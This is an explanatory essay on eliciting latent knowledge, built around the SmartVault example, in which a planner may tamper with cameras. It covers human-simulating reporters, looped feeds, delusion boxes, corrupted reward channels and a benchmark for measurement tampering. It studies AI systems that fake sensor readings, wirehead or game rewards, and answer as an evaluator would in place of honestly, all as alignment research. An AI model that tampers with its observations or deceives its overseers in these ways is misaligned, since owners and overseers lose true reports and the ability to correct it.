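# Facts a predictor cannot know and facts it need not represent: sensor tampering and the limits of eliciting latent knowledge

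## A predictor, its sensors and the fact it may not hold

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, even where humans cannot check the answer. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

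Christiano and colleagues' main example is a model that forecasts camera footage. Some courses of action lead to reassuring footage only because something has interfered with the camera. Tampering is any event that makes sensor readings look normal while breaking their usual link to what they measure. They want the model to report tampering, and they start from the intuition that a model good enough to forecast the footage must in some sense know about the tampering.

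Before asking how to elicit a fact from a predictor, we have to ask whether the predictor represents it at all. It may not, either because no evidence could settle the fact or because the predictor may not need the available evidence to forecast accurately. From the outside, both cases look like the one ELK researchers usually have in mind, where the model represents the fact but it is hard to extract.

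### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and many actuators (devices that act on the world, such as locks and motors), and the right combination of actuators can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

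The predictor, the central part of that system, takes the camera's readings so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A planner searches for action sequences whose forecasts look good. To automate the search, the developers ask people to judge forecast videos, train another model to imitate their judgements, and have the planner choose the action sequence whose forecast that model scores highest.

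People can follow some action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the forecast video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake can then get the same score as one that stops the thief. This can happen even if the planner isn't trying to deceive anyone, because it selects for good-looking video and tampering is one way to get it. Adding more cameras that watch one another would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but won't rely on it, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat every camera at once.

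*DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) describes a predictor of roughly this kind, a video model for two-armed robots that generates future frames from a single starting frame and a given sequence of movements. One purpose of such models is to compare candidate actions before a robot performs any of them.

### Training loss

The developers train the predictor on records of past episodes. Write $o_{\le t}$ for the readings up to time $t$, $a$ for the action sequence and $o_{>t}$ for the readings that came afterwards. A predictor with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(o_{>t} \mid o_{\le t}, a)$ to each possible continuation. The training loss is a number that measures how badly these forecasts fit the records. A common choice is the average, over $N$ episodes, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

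$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\left(o^{(i)}_{>t} \mid o^{(i)}_{\le t}, a^{(i)}\right)$$

With natural logarithms, an episode to which the predictor gave probability 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the average, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes $\theta$ in many small steps that tend to lower $L$. Over many episodes, the loss is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match the true probabilities of the readings given the inputs.

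The diamond appears nowhere in this formula. It can affect the loss only by way of the readings.

Christiano and colleagues state their problem relative to a given model, loss and training method, and leave the choice of loss open. A solution has to add the ability to answer questions in ordinary language, while using a similar amount of computation and keeping the model's performance on the original loss about the same.

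### What it means to represent a fact

Whether a network represents a fact is a question about its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers use "represent" in weaker and stronger senses, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels. At the weakest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. At the middle level, the information must also bear on the system's goals and be in a format that later stages could use. At the strongest level, later stages must also use it.

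The retina illustrates the first gap. Its signals carry enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout could name the object. A monkey judging which way a field of dots is moving illustrates the second gap. Several parts of its nervous system may carry information about direction, but only those whose activity affects the judgement count at the strongest level.

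The strong sense of "represent" is the useful one for the vault. In this sense, a predictor represents the diamond's location if it has an internal quantity that tracks the location, that an outsider can read out easily, and that the predictor uses in its computation.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria that an experimenter can check. A simple function, often just a weighted sum of activations, has to recover the fact from the network's internal state. No comparably simple function should recover it from the raw input or the output, because finding it inside the network would then be uninformative. For example, if the vault's action sequence contains an explicit command to switch off a camera, we learn little from finding a copy of that command inside the predictor. Finally, changing the internal quantity should change the output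 in the corresponding way.

Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network produced negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar test on a network that predicts moves in a board game. The experimenters altered its activations to flip one tile from "yours" to "mine", then compared the predicted moves before and after.

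Accurate forecasts are not enough, by these criteria, to show that a predictor has a model of what it predicts. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and Li and colleagues see little point in saying it has a model of the game.

### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The people judging a plan could then reject it if the answer was bad, even if the video looked good.

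The developers need questions with known answers to train the reporter, so they start with easy episodes. In these, a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious, so people can label what happened with confidence. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these episodes will still answer correctly when the plans get too complicated for people to follow.

This training could produce two very different reporters. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities attached to the dependencies. The direct translator converts the predictor's own beliefs into human terms. If the predictor has a variable recording what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those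 variables for the diamond and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's pack. The human simulator works out its answer without those variables, by predicting what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the video, including the forecast part.

On the easy episodes, people are right about the diamond, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. If the predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the robber's pack, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. When some labels are mistaken, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

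Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in code. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" run commands that may alter it. Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code behind the other two measurements. The robber removes the diamond, but all three readings still indicate that it is there.

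The training data has a trusted part of 5,000 programs, in which the measurements always agree with the truth, and an untrusted part of 20,000. In 40% of the untrusted programs, every measurement is positive and the diamond is present. In another 10%, every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. A classifier that sees correct labels only for the trusted part could fit them perfectly by learning to detect either diamonds or three positive measurements.

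In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that this ambiguity is general. Feedback can be correct throughout training even if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside it. In that case, a training method that does not favor any of the models that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same contrast to language models, and proposes training them under many levels of oversight in the hope that at deployment they will give the answers an ideal evaluator would accept.

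In the proof, an answer is honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, given what it observes, and truthful if it gives the actual value. If a weather model detects that its wind gauge has jammed, for example, it has to estimate the wind speed from its other instruments and how windy the place usually is, so its best guess can be honest but wrong.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world, so the model always has some probability for the thing in question. They acknowledge that if a question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the model, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

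### The looped recording

Suppose a proposed action sequence leaves a service port open. At midnight a thief uses the port to replace the camera feed with an hour-old recording of the quiet room. The monitor then shows the diamond on its pedestal, whether the thief takes it or loses his nerve and leaves without it. The camera is the only sensor, and nobody restores the feed before the forecast ends at six in the morning.

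To forecast the feed after midnight, the predictor must account for what the recording contains and whether it keeps playing. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the normal explanation for a steady image, which is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation no longer applies after midnight. The forecast looks the same, but its mechanism (the internal reason a model produces a given output on a given input) is different.

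Two facts about the scene are easy to confuse: that the feed is a recording, and whether the diamond has gone. The intuition behind ELK applies most directly to the first. As Christiano and colleagues put it, a predictor could hardly forecast a camera that has stopped showing the room unless it "knew" about the tampering. It is less clear whether the forecast also requires a belief about the diamond, since a predictor might track the diamond all night or stop at midnight. Which of these a counterexample may assume depends on what counts as knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues offer only informal criteria for that.

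The answer also depends on who has access to what. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for an agent with direct access to it, and latent otherwise. A latent variable can become observable. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. The diamond is latent for both the owner and the predictor. A seismograph under the floor, or a guard with a key, might supply evidence that the camera does not.

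If the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and the thief has in fact taken it, any of four situations could lie behind the answer:

1. No evidence exists: neither the predictor's inputs nor any observation on a stated list of allowed ones carries information about the theft, which makes it an unknowable fact relative to that list.
2. Evidence exists but prediction does not need it: someone could infer the theft from the inputs, yet inputs with a theft and inputs without one can call for the same forecast, so that ignoring this loss-irrelevant fact costs no training loss.
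3. The theft shapes the forecast, but no efficient procedure can read it off from the predictor's computation, a possibility raised in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*
4. The predictor represents the theft and the reporter does not report it, as happens when training has produced a human simulator.

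## Facts that no observation could reveal

Evidence changes a belief only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. A fact is unknowable, relative to a list of allowed observations, if nothing on the list could ever produce such evidence. Write $T$ for "someone has tampered with the sensors" and $e$ for a complete record, meaning the predictor's inputs together with the results of any allowed observations. Tampering is unknowable if

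$$P(e \mid T) = P(e \mid \text{not } T) \quad \text{for every possible record } e$$

and if this stays true however people choose which allowed observations to make.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows what follows:

$$\frac{P(T \mid e)}{P(\text{not } T \mid e)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(e \mid T)}{P(e \mid \text{not } T)}$$

If the two likelihoods are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who starts by giving tampering a 1% probability will still give it 1% after any amount of footage.

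If tampering changes the likelihood of observations even slightly, they provide evidence about it. Suppose an hour passes without an anomaly with probability 0.95 if someone has tampered and 0.999 if nobody has, independently of other hours. Each clean hour multiplies the odds of tampering by about 0.951. A hundred clean hours multiply them by about 0.0065, so a 1% probability of tampering falls to about 0.007%. An hour with an anomaly multiplies the odds by 50, which raises a 1% probability to about 34%, and a second such hour raises it to 96%. Tampering therefore stays unknowable only if the faked readings also reproduce the rate at which untampered sensors glitch.

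The equality has to hold for whole records because observations that are uninformative alone can be informative together. Suppose the vault has an encrypted log of everyone who enters. The log and the key each look like random digits. Neither alone changes anyone's belief about whether a theft occurred, but together they could show whether one did.

No alarm can detect a fact that the allowed records cannot reveal. If an alarm that examines those records goes off in 5% of tampered vaults and misses the other 95%, it also goes off in 5% of untampered vaults. *STAR-GRPO* (2026), which concerns models that earn high reward scores without deserving them, shows a similar limit. The observed scores have the same distribution in two cases, one in which every score is clean and one in which an attack has inflated every score, so any detector will raise false alarms in the first case, miss attacks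 in the second, or both.

### Which observations are allowed

In the looped-recording example, if the list contains only the camera, the observations available before the forecast ends at six cannot show whether the thief took the diamond. Adding the seismograph or the guard to the list might provide the missing evidence.

Whether a fact is knowable depends on which observations count: those from the sensors already installed, those from any sensor the owner could afford, or those from any physically possible experiment. Adding observations can make more facts knowable, never fewer. The claim "nobody could detect this tampering" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which observations count and by when they must be made. A theft that is unknowable at six may be obvious when the owner unlocks the vault at nine. Very few facts remain unknowable if every physically possible experiment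 counts. Hiding a fact from all of those experiments takes something like the tiny machines in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which can fake the result of almost any experiment.

### The plan as evidence

Tampering can leave no trace in any later reading and still be knowable, because the predictor also receives the action sequence that causes it.

Suppose 1% of plans tamper with the camera. A command that rewrites the camera's memory appears in 90% of those plans and in 0.1% of the rest. Finding the command in a plan multiplies the odds of tampering by 900, which raises the probability from 1% to about 90%. If the fake footage is perfect, watching it doesn't change that probability.

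People see the same plan but may not understand it. The Alignment Research Center says the tiny machines in its example are a problem only if the people overseeing the system notice nothing suspicious in the actions that build them.

The predictor also needs a way to learn that the command is linked to tampering. It could learn this from episodes in which the same command produced a visible glitch, or from general knowledge of how cameras work. Otherwise, it would have no reason to associate the command with tampering rather than routine maintenance, and the plan would not be evidence of tampering either.

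How much the readings reveal depends on what the thief knows. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, John Wentworth imagines a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief has never noticed, the screen will show a flawless diamond, and a comparison with earlier footage will expose the tampering. But a thief who has the real diamond can use it to generate the picture, flaw included, so the forecast readings are the same whether or not he steals it. Wentworth has no solution for this case but expects one exists, because the actions still carry information about the theft. A commenter adds that the readings from before the tampering may carry information too. Something in them led the predictor to forecast a thief, but only the predictor has learned which signs matter.

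### A screen that was there from the start

Suppose the thief put up the screen before the first reading, and that it responds to every action exactly as the real room would. The vault's plan did not cause the screen, and the earlier footage also came from the screen. Wentworth calls this "starting in the Matrix" and concludes that no method can handle it even in principle, because a method needs some readings of the real room. The screen is unknowable relative to the vault's own sensors, though a guard who walked behind it would find it at once. If the prior probability of such a screen is 1%, an honest reporter would have to keep saying that the camera is probably fine, and it would be wrong in one vault out of a hundred.

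This case is less worrying for alignment than it looks. The planner's search can make tampering more common only by choosing plans that cause it, and those plans are evidence for anyone who understands what the actions do. A screen that was already there is equally likely whichever plan the planner picks, so searching harder cannot make it more common. One exception is a screen the system put up during an earlier episode, where the evidence is in the earlier plan, if someone kept it.

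Wentworth also describes a thief who has access to the predictor and the reporter. The thief can run the predictor and do something other than what it forecasts, or run the reporter and do the opposite of what it answers. This is a diagonalization argument, a method from logic that takes any proposed answer and constructs a case in which it is wrong.

Giving probabilities does not help. Suppose the reporter gives a probability $p$ of theft, and the thief steals the diamond if $p$ is below 0.5 and leaves it otherwise. If we score the reporter by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, its loss is always at least 0.69, which is what it would get by always answering 50%.

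The reporter fails in this case because its answer is one of the causes of the event it is about, not because evidence is missing. A guard could check the pedestal afterwards. Even beforehand, someone who knew the thief's rule and the reporter's answer could work out what the thief would do, as long as the thief never saw their conclusion. Wentworth thinks ELK may be unsolvable in principle against such a thief, depending on what guarantee one wants, and proposes assuming that thieves have no such access. He would not endorse that assumption for the alignment problem as a whole.

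### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave a formal model of an agent that can control its own inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that stands between the environment and the agent. At step $t$ the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the box runs. The agent's action is a pair $\langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, consisting of this program and an ordinary action on the inner environment. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. If the agent sends a program that always outputs the same picture, the picture carries no information about what is happening inside.

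Anyone who reads the actions can still tell that the box is on, because the actions include the program. The state of the inner environment, however, no longer affects the observations. Someone could keep estimating that state from the earlier observations and the ordinary actions, but no new observations would correct the estimate.

The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a delusion box likely. Here too, the agent learns what its actions do from experience in which it could observe their effects.

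They then ask which agents would use the box:

- An agent that maximizes reward sets its reward to the maximum, 1. It does so at the latest when its probability that a box exists exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.
- An agent whose goal is defined on observations programs the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal.
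- An agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the environment from output it wrote itself.

The SmartVault's planner resembles an agent whose goal is defined on observations, since it scores plans by their predicted sensor readings. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's values on its model of the environment instead. This requires an accurate model. It could help when the plan reveals the tampering, but the model cannot become accurate about a fact that no observation bears on.

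Sometimes an agent fails to learn a knowable fact because it stops looking. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that values only preserving its own program, in an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent will never know. The change is still knowable in the sense used here, which includes observations the agent could make but doesn't, because trying the action once more would reveal it.

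### The corrupted-reward theorem

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

In their model, each state $s$ that the agent can be in has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes, $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. For every such world they construct a twin in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption undoes the reversal:

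$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(r) = C_s(1 - r)$$

Substituting one into the other gives $C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s)$. The two worlds produce the same observed rewards, so an agent cannot distinguish them, whatever policy it uses to choose actions.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking cakes. Either the sensor is accurate and the robot's owners want it to shower, or they want cakes and the sensor reverses every reward. Over ten steps, a robot that showers $k$ times earns a true reward of $k$ in the first case and $10 - k$ in the second. In at least one case, it must fall at least 5 short of the 10 it could have earned. The worst possible robot falls 10 short. Everitt and colleagues proved in general that every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half of the largest shortfall any policy can have.

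The theorem concerns guarantees, so a robot can still make a reasonable bet. A robot that assigns a 1% prior to its sensor being reversed can follow the sensor and, if the prior is right, do well 99% of the time, but no observation will ever give it reason to revise that 1%.

The result depends on the assumption that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because under that assumption the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. A real thief has to tamper with physical things such as wires and screens, and physics rules out most corruption functions. For the vault, the result supports the more modest conclusion that any belief about the diamond has to rest on some assumption about how the readings relate to it. That assumption cannot come from the readings alone.

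Limiting the amount of corruption does not by itself prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues also considered easy environments, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, many states are good, and only a few are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do almost as badly as possible. In their construction, only two states are corrupt. The state the agent prefers can have the lowest true reward, while the state with the lowest observed reward has the highest true reward. With 100 states at risk of corruption, the agent loses 0.99 out of a possible 1 in reward at every step.

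*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes a different limit, where an adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observed rewards. It constructs two worlds with identical observed rewards whose true values differ by at least a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so making corruption a hundred times rarer shrinks this minimum gap only tenfold.

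Observing a state's reward from other states does help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt state that appears to have a high reward. A robot that can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower has a way to check. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from somewhere known to be safe, such as the lab. Observing each one from more than $2q$ states is also enough when at most $q$ are corrupt (three states when $q = 1$), because most of the observations are then correct.

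This method fails when all the witnesses give the same false account. Unless it assumes some limit on corruption, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. *STAR-GRPO* describes the same limit for methods that compare several scores of one answer. If an attack shifts all the scores equally, the differences between them do not change.

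Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the twin worlds into a game. One of two buttons earns a point, and a scorekeeper announces the result of each press. After four rounds the announcements flip, so either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying. Playing more rounds cannot show which happened, but comparing the announcement with a verified record of the real result can, even for a single round after the flip. One round is enough because in this game a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

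Nik Khah gave language models that record and asked whether the scorekeeper was honest. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model that had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, identified every lying scorekeeper. But when nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, it called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, although it answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer. The record contained enough information to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest, but the model often failed to use it.

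An agent can also limit the damage from corrupt rewards without learning which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the states with high observed reward instead of going to the state with the highest. In their easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average. The robot still can't tell whether the shower is corrupt, but it is unlikely to end up there. This works only if states that are truly good greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

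### Is an unobservable difference a difference?

One could object that a theft no observation could reveal is not worth calling a theft, because the owner loses nothing if the thing on the pedestal will look, weigh and sell like a diamond forever. Some philosophers have gone further and held that a statement about the world is meaningless unless some possible observation would bear on its truth.

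In most of the cases above, the objection fails because it rests on a short list of observations. The owner's camera cannot reveal the theft, but the thief has the diamond in his hand. Such missing observations matter more when the hidden facts are about people. Christiano and colleagues worry about cameras that show happy humans regardless of what is really happening, and the real humans could easily observe their own situation.

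A harder version allows any observation by anyone from now on. Suppose the thief leaves an atom-for-atom copy, burns the original and dies without telling anyone. No later experiment could show that he was there. But anyone standing in the room that night would have seen him. The objector would have to say that destroying the last evidence changed what happened the night before, and I find that much harder to accept than an unknowable theft.

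The objection is still somewhat persuasive when the copy is perfect and nobody is affected, since an owner might reasonably not care which diamond is on the pedestal. The Alignment Research Center similarly concedes that if the robber's actions leave the diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define what he did as "not stealing the diamond". But this test depends on what causes the image. A screen produces the right image for an abnormal reason, so it fails the test even if no sensor in the vault could show the difference.

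An unknowable fact can also matter to a decision made in advance. If the diamond is worth $1,000,000 and there is a 1% chance that a thief will replace it undetectably, the expected loss is $10,000. A better lock that cuts the chance to 0.1% is worth up to $9,000 to the owner, even though no later reading will show whether the lock made a difference.

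## Facts that accurate prediction does not require

In the looped-recording example, the predictor had no evidence about whether the thief would lose his nerve. Suppose instead that the plan determines whether he takes the diamond. Two plans leave the service port open, and under both the thief loops the feed at midnight. The first plan unlocks the glass case around the diamond, so he takes it, while the second keeps the case locked, so he goes home without it. Anyone who understands the plans can work out which one loses the diamond. But the camera shows the same recording under both, so the predictor can forecast the recording without working out whether the diamond is stolen.

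### Merging inputs

Write $x$ for the predictor's whole input, meaning the readings so far and the plan. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ call for the same prediction if

$$P(o_{>t} \mid x) = P(o_{>t} \mid x')$$

for every possible continuation $o_{>t}$. A predictor can merge two such inputs, treating them as one, without increasing its loss. A fact is loss-irrelevant if someone could infer it from the input, but inputs that differ on it can call for the same prediction. The theft is loss-irrelevant here because the predictor can merge the two plans.

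"Could infer" means that the input contains the information, even if few people have the skill to extract it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams camera and laser-scanner data to a human. The human cannot interpret the laser points, but the drone's AI may use them to make good guesses about the shape and distance of nearby objects.

A fact can be loss-irrelevant for some inputs and not for others. While the camera works, a predictor that ignores thefts will forecast badly, because a stolen diamond disappears from the picture. It can ignore thefts without increasing its loss only after midnight. Whether a fact is loss-irrelevant also depends on the length of the forecast. If the forecast ran until nine and the owner restored the feed at eight, the two plans would require different predictions.

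The idea of merging comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies what one must remember about a process's past to predict its future. *Computational Mechanics* treats two histories as equivalent if and only if they give the same distribution of futures, and calls the resulting classes causal states. According to *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, causal states are the simplest states that predict the future as well as possible. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes a version for systems that turn one sequence into another, as the vault turns actions into readings.

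For a system that can still act, the corresponding class is a predictive state, which contains all histories that give the same probabilities to all future observations under all future actions. This is a stricter condition than giving the same forecast for one plan. If some action could still restore the feed at one in the morning, the histories with and without the theft belong to different predictive states, because that action would reveal whether the theft happened. But if no episode in the training data includes that action, a predictor can merge the two histories without increasing its training loss.

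### Why conditional independence is the wrong test

It is tempting to define irrelevance another way. One could call a fact $F$ irrelevant if learning it would not improve the forecast of someone who already has the whole input:

$$P(o_{>t} \mid x, F) = P(o_{>t} \mid x)$$

This is conditional independence, and it holds trivially whenever the input fixes the fact. The test would therefore count every fact that the plan settles as irrelevant, even one that changes the forecast. Suppose a plan switches off the lights while the camera is working. The lights matter a great deal, because switching them off changes the forecast from a diamond to a black screen. But someone who has read the plan already knows that the lights will be off, so telling them again would not change their forecast.

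Replacing the whole input with the merged class does not help. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) explains that the past and the future are independent given the causal state. The class therefore already includes everything about the past that affects the forecast, so the lights pass this test as well.

Whether accurate prediction requires a fact depends on whether that fact can vary within a class. While the camera works, a lit room and a dark room call for different predictions, so they are never in the same class. The two looped plans are in the same class, although only one of them loses the diamond.

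### What merging costs

Suppose the two looped plans are equally common, and that at six the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 under either. In the remaining 1% of cases the recording has failed. With logarithms to base 2, which measure loss in bits, a predictor that considers each plan separately and gives the right probability has an average loss of

$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

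A predictor that merges the plans makes the same forecast and also loses 0.081 bits, so merging costs nothing.

In general, let $P$ and $Q$ be the right forecasts under two equally common plans, and let $M$ be their average. Merging the plans costs

$$H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$$

where the entropy $H$ is the average loss of a forecast that gives the true probabilities. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences* (2019) gives this formula for any pair of weights, under the name generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, and uses it in studying how much information a dataset loses when someone merges two of its values. For the camera, $P$ and $Q$ are the same, so the cost is zero.

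Now suppose the developers put a scale under the pedestal that the thief cannot fake, and that in 1 episode in 1,000 the predictor must also forecast its reading. A predictor that distinguishes the plans can forecast the reading with certainty and have no loss, while one that merges them must give each reading a 50% probability and has a loss of 1 bit. Averaged over all episodes with these plans, merging adds 0.001 bits of loss per episode. Giving the camera a 98.6% chance of showing the diamond, instead of the correct 99%, would add about as much.

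Ignoring a tiny difference that appears in every episode can increase a predictor's average loss as much as ignoring a large difference that appears rarely. If there were no scale, and the camera showed a diamond with probability 0.98 after a theft and 0.99 otherwise, merging the plans would increase the average loss by about 0.0012 bits.

Irrelevance is therefore a matter of degree. Whether training eliminates a loss of 0.001 bits depends partly on what else the predictor could learn with the same capacity. Better forecasts of shadows, which appear on ordinary nights too, might reduce the loss more. *Q-Search Trees* (2019) uses a similar measure of the loss from merging for agents whose limited computation forces them to simplify the world. None of these losses reflects the diamond's value, so the owner could lose a fortune over a fact that improves prediction by only 0.001 bits.

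### Loss-irrelevant and unknowable facts

Two questions distinguish loss-irrelevant facts from facts the predictor cannot know. In the table, "right prediction" means the true probability distribution of the readings given the input.

| Does the input reveal the fact? | Does the fact change the right prediction? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An accurate predictor has to respond to it | Whether a thief loops the feed before he walks in |
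| Yes | No | Loss-irrelevant | Whether he can open the glass case after looping the feed |
| No | No | Unknowable, if no other allowed observation helps | Whether he loses his nerve after looping the feed |
| No | Yes | Impossible | None |

The last combination is impossible because the right prediction depends only on the input. A fact that the input does not reveal can still affect what the camera later shows. For example, a light bulb may burn out at two in the morning. The predictor can allow for that possibility in its forecast, but it cannot make a different forecast for the nights when the bulb will fail.

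The first row needs some care, because a looped feed can look exactly like a quiet night. The predictor could give both the same forecast, so whether the feed is looped is loss-irrelevant between those two inputs. But a thief who walks in without looping the feed appears on camera. To forecast a quiet picture on a night with a thief, the predictor must detect something in the plan that distinguishes a thief who loops the feed from one who doesn't. Once it has done that, it has no similar need to determine whether he gets the diamond.

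### The predictor that stops tracking the diamond

In *Is ELK enough?*, Adam Shimi used this possibility to argue that the owner might not learn about a theft even if someone solved ELK. The piece is a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles.

Shimi considers plans that tamper with every sensor so that the sensors show what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. He calls this "going into the matrix". After that, a plan can do anything as long as the real readings never return. Some of these plans lose the diamond and others keep it. The plan contains all the information needed to tell which, unlike in the case where a screen was there from the start.

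An accurate predictor could handle these plans as follows:

1. Before the tampering, it has a variable for the diamond and uses it to forecast the footage.
2. Once the tampering starts, the real diamond no longer affects the readings, so the predictor stops tracking it.
3. The predictor still has to forecast the diamond in the fake footage. That diamond behaves exactly as the real one would have if the vault had done nothing, so the predictor reuses the same variable.
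4. Someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault. The direct translator consults the diamond variable and answers yes, whichever plan the vault follows.

The direct translator translates correctly, but the predictor has only one diamond variable, and after the tampering that variable describes a picture. Better training for the reporter would not help, because the predictor does not represent the state of the real diamond.

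Shimi argues that such a predictor is possible, accurate, and somewhat more efficient than one that tracks both diamonds, though he does not argue that training is likely to produce it. The case still matters to Christiano and colleagues because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

Wentworth describes a related possibility in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*. An efficient predictor might use a "lazy" data structure, which computes each part only when something needs it, and so might compute nothing about the room behind a screen. The right answer to a question about the diamond would then be that the predictor has no belief about it. That answer would at least warn the owner, whereas a reused variable produces a confident yes.

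In both cases the predictor may have learned enough about vaults and thieves to infer what happened, and Wentworth suggests running that knowledge forward from outside the predictor. Friedl and colleagues' proof excludes the possibility that such knowledge goes unused, because it assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. Such an agent would have a belief about the diamond whenever its model implied one, but a predictor that computes only what affects its loss might not.

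### A better question, and a smarter machine

Shimi's first remedy is to ask whether the sensors have been tampered with, rather than asking about the diamond. The predictor can stop tracking the diamond only if it knows that the real readings will not come back. So even if it has no belief about the diamond, it should have one about the sensors, and a solution to ELK should answer the question about tampering truthfully.

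This is close to the question Christiano and colleagues originally wanted to ask. They think it would be enough for people to learn whether the video shows what is happening in the room. People could then reject any plan for which the answer was no, without knowing how the tampering worked or what happened to the diamond. They would also reject plans that tamper with the camera but leave the diamond alone, though few owners would mind losing those plans.

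Shimi still worries about changing the question. He started with a plain question about a physical object, and even a perfect translator could not answer it. If other plans make the new question unanswerable in the same way, people would have to know all the right questions in advance.

In his second example, which is meant to show such a plan, the vault builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot work out exactly what the child will do, but it can tell that the sensors will show the same thing whatever the child does. Shimi compares this to playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen. Most opponents could not foresee his moves but could be sure he would win.

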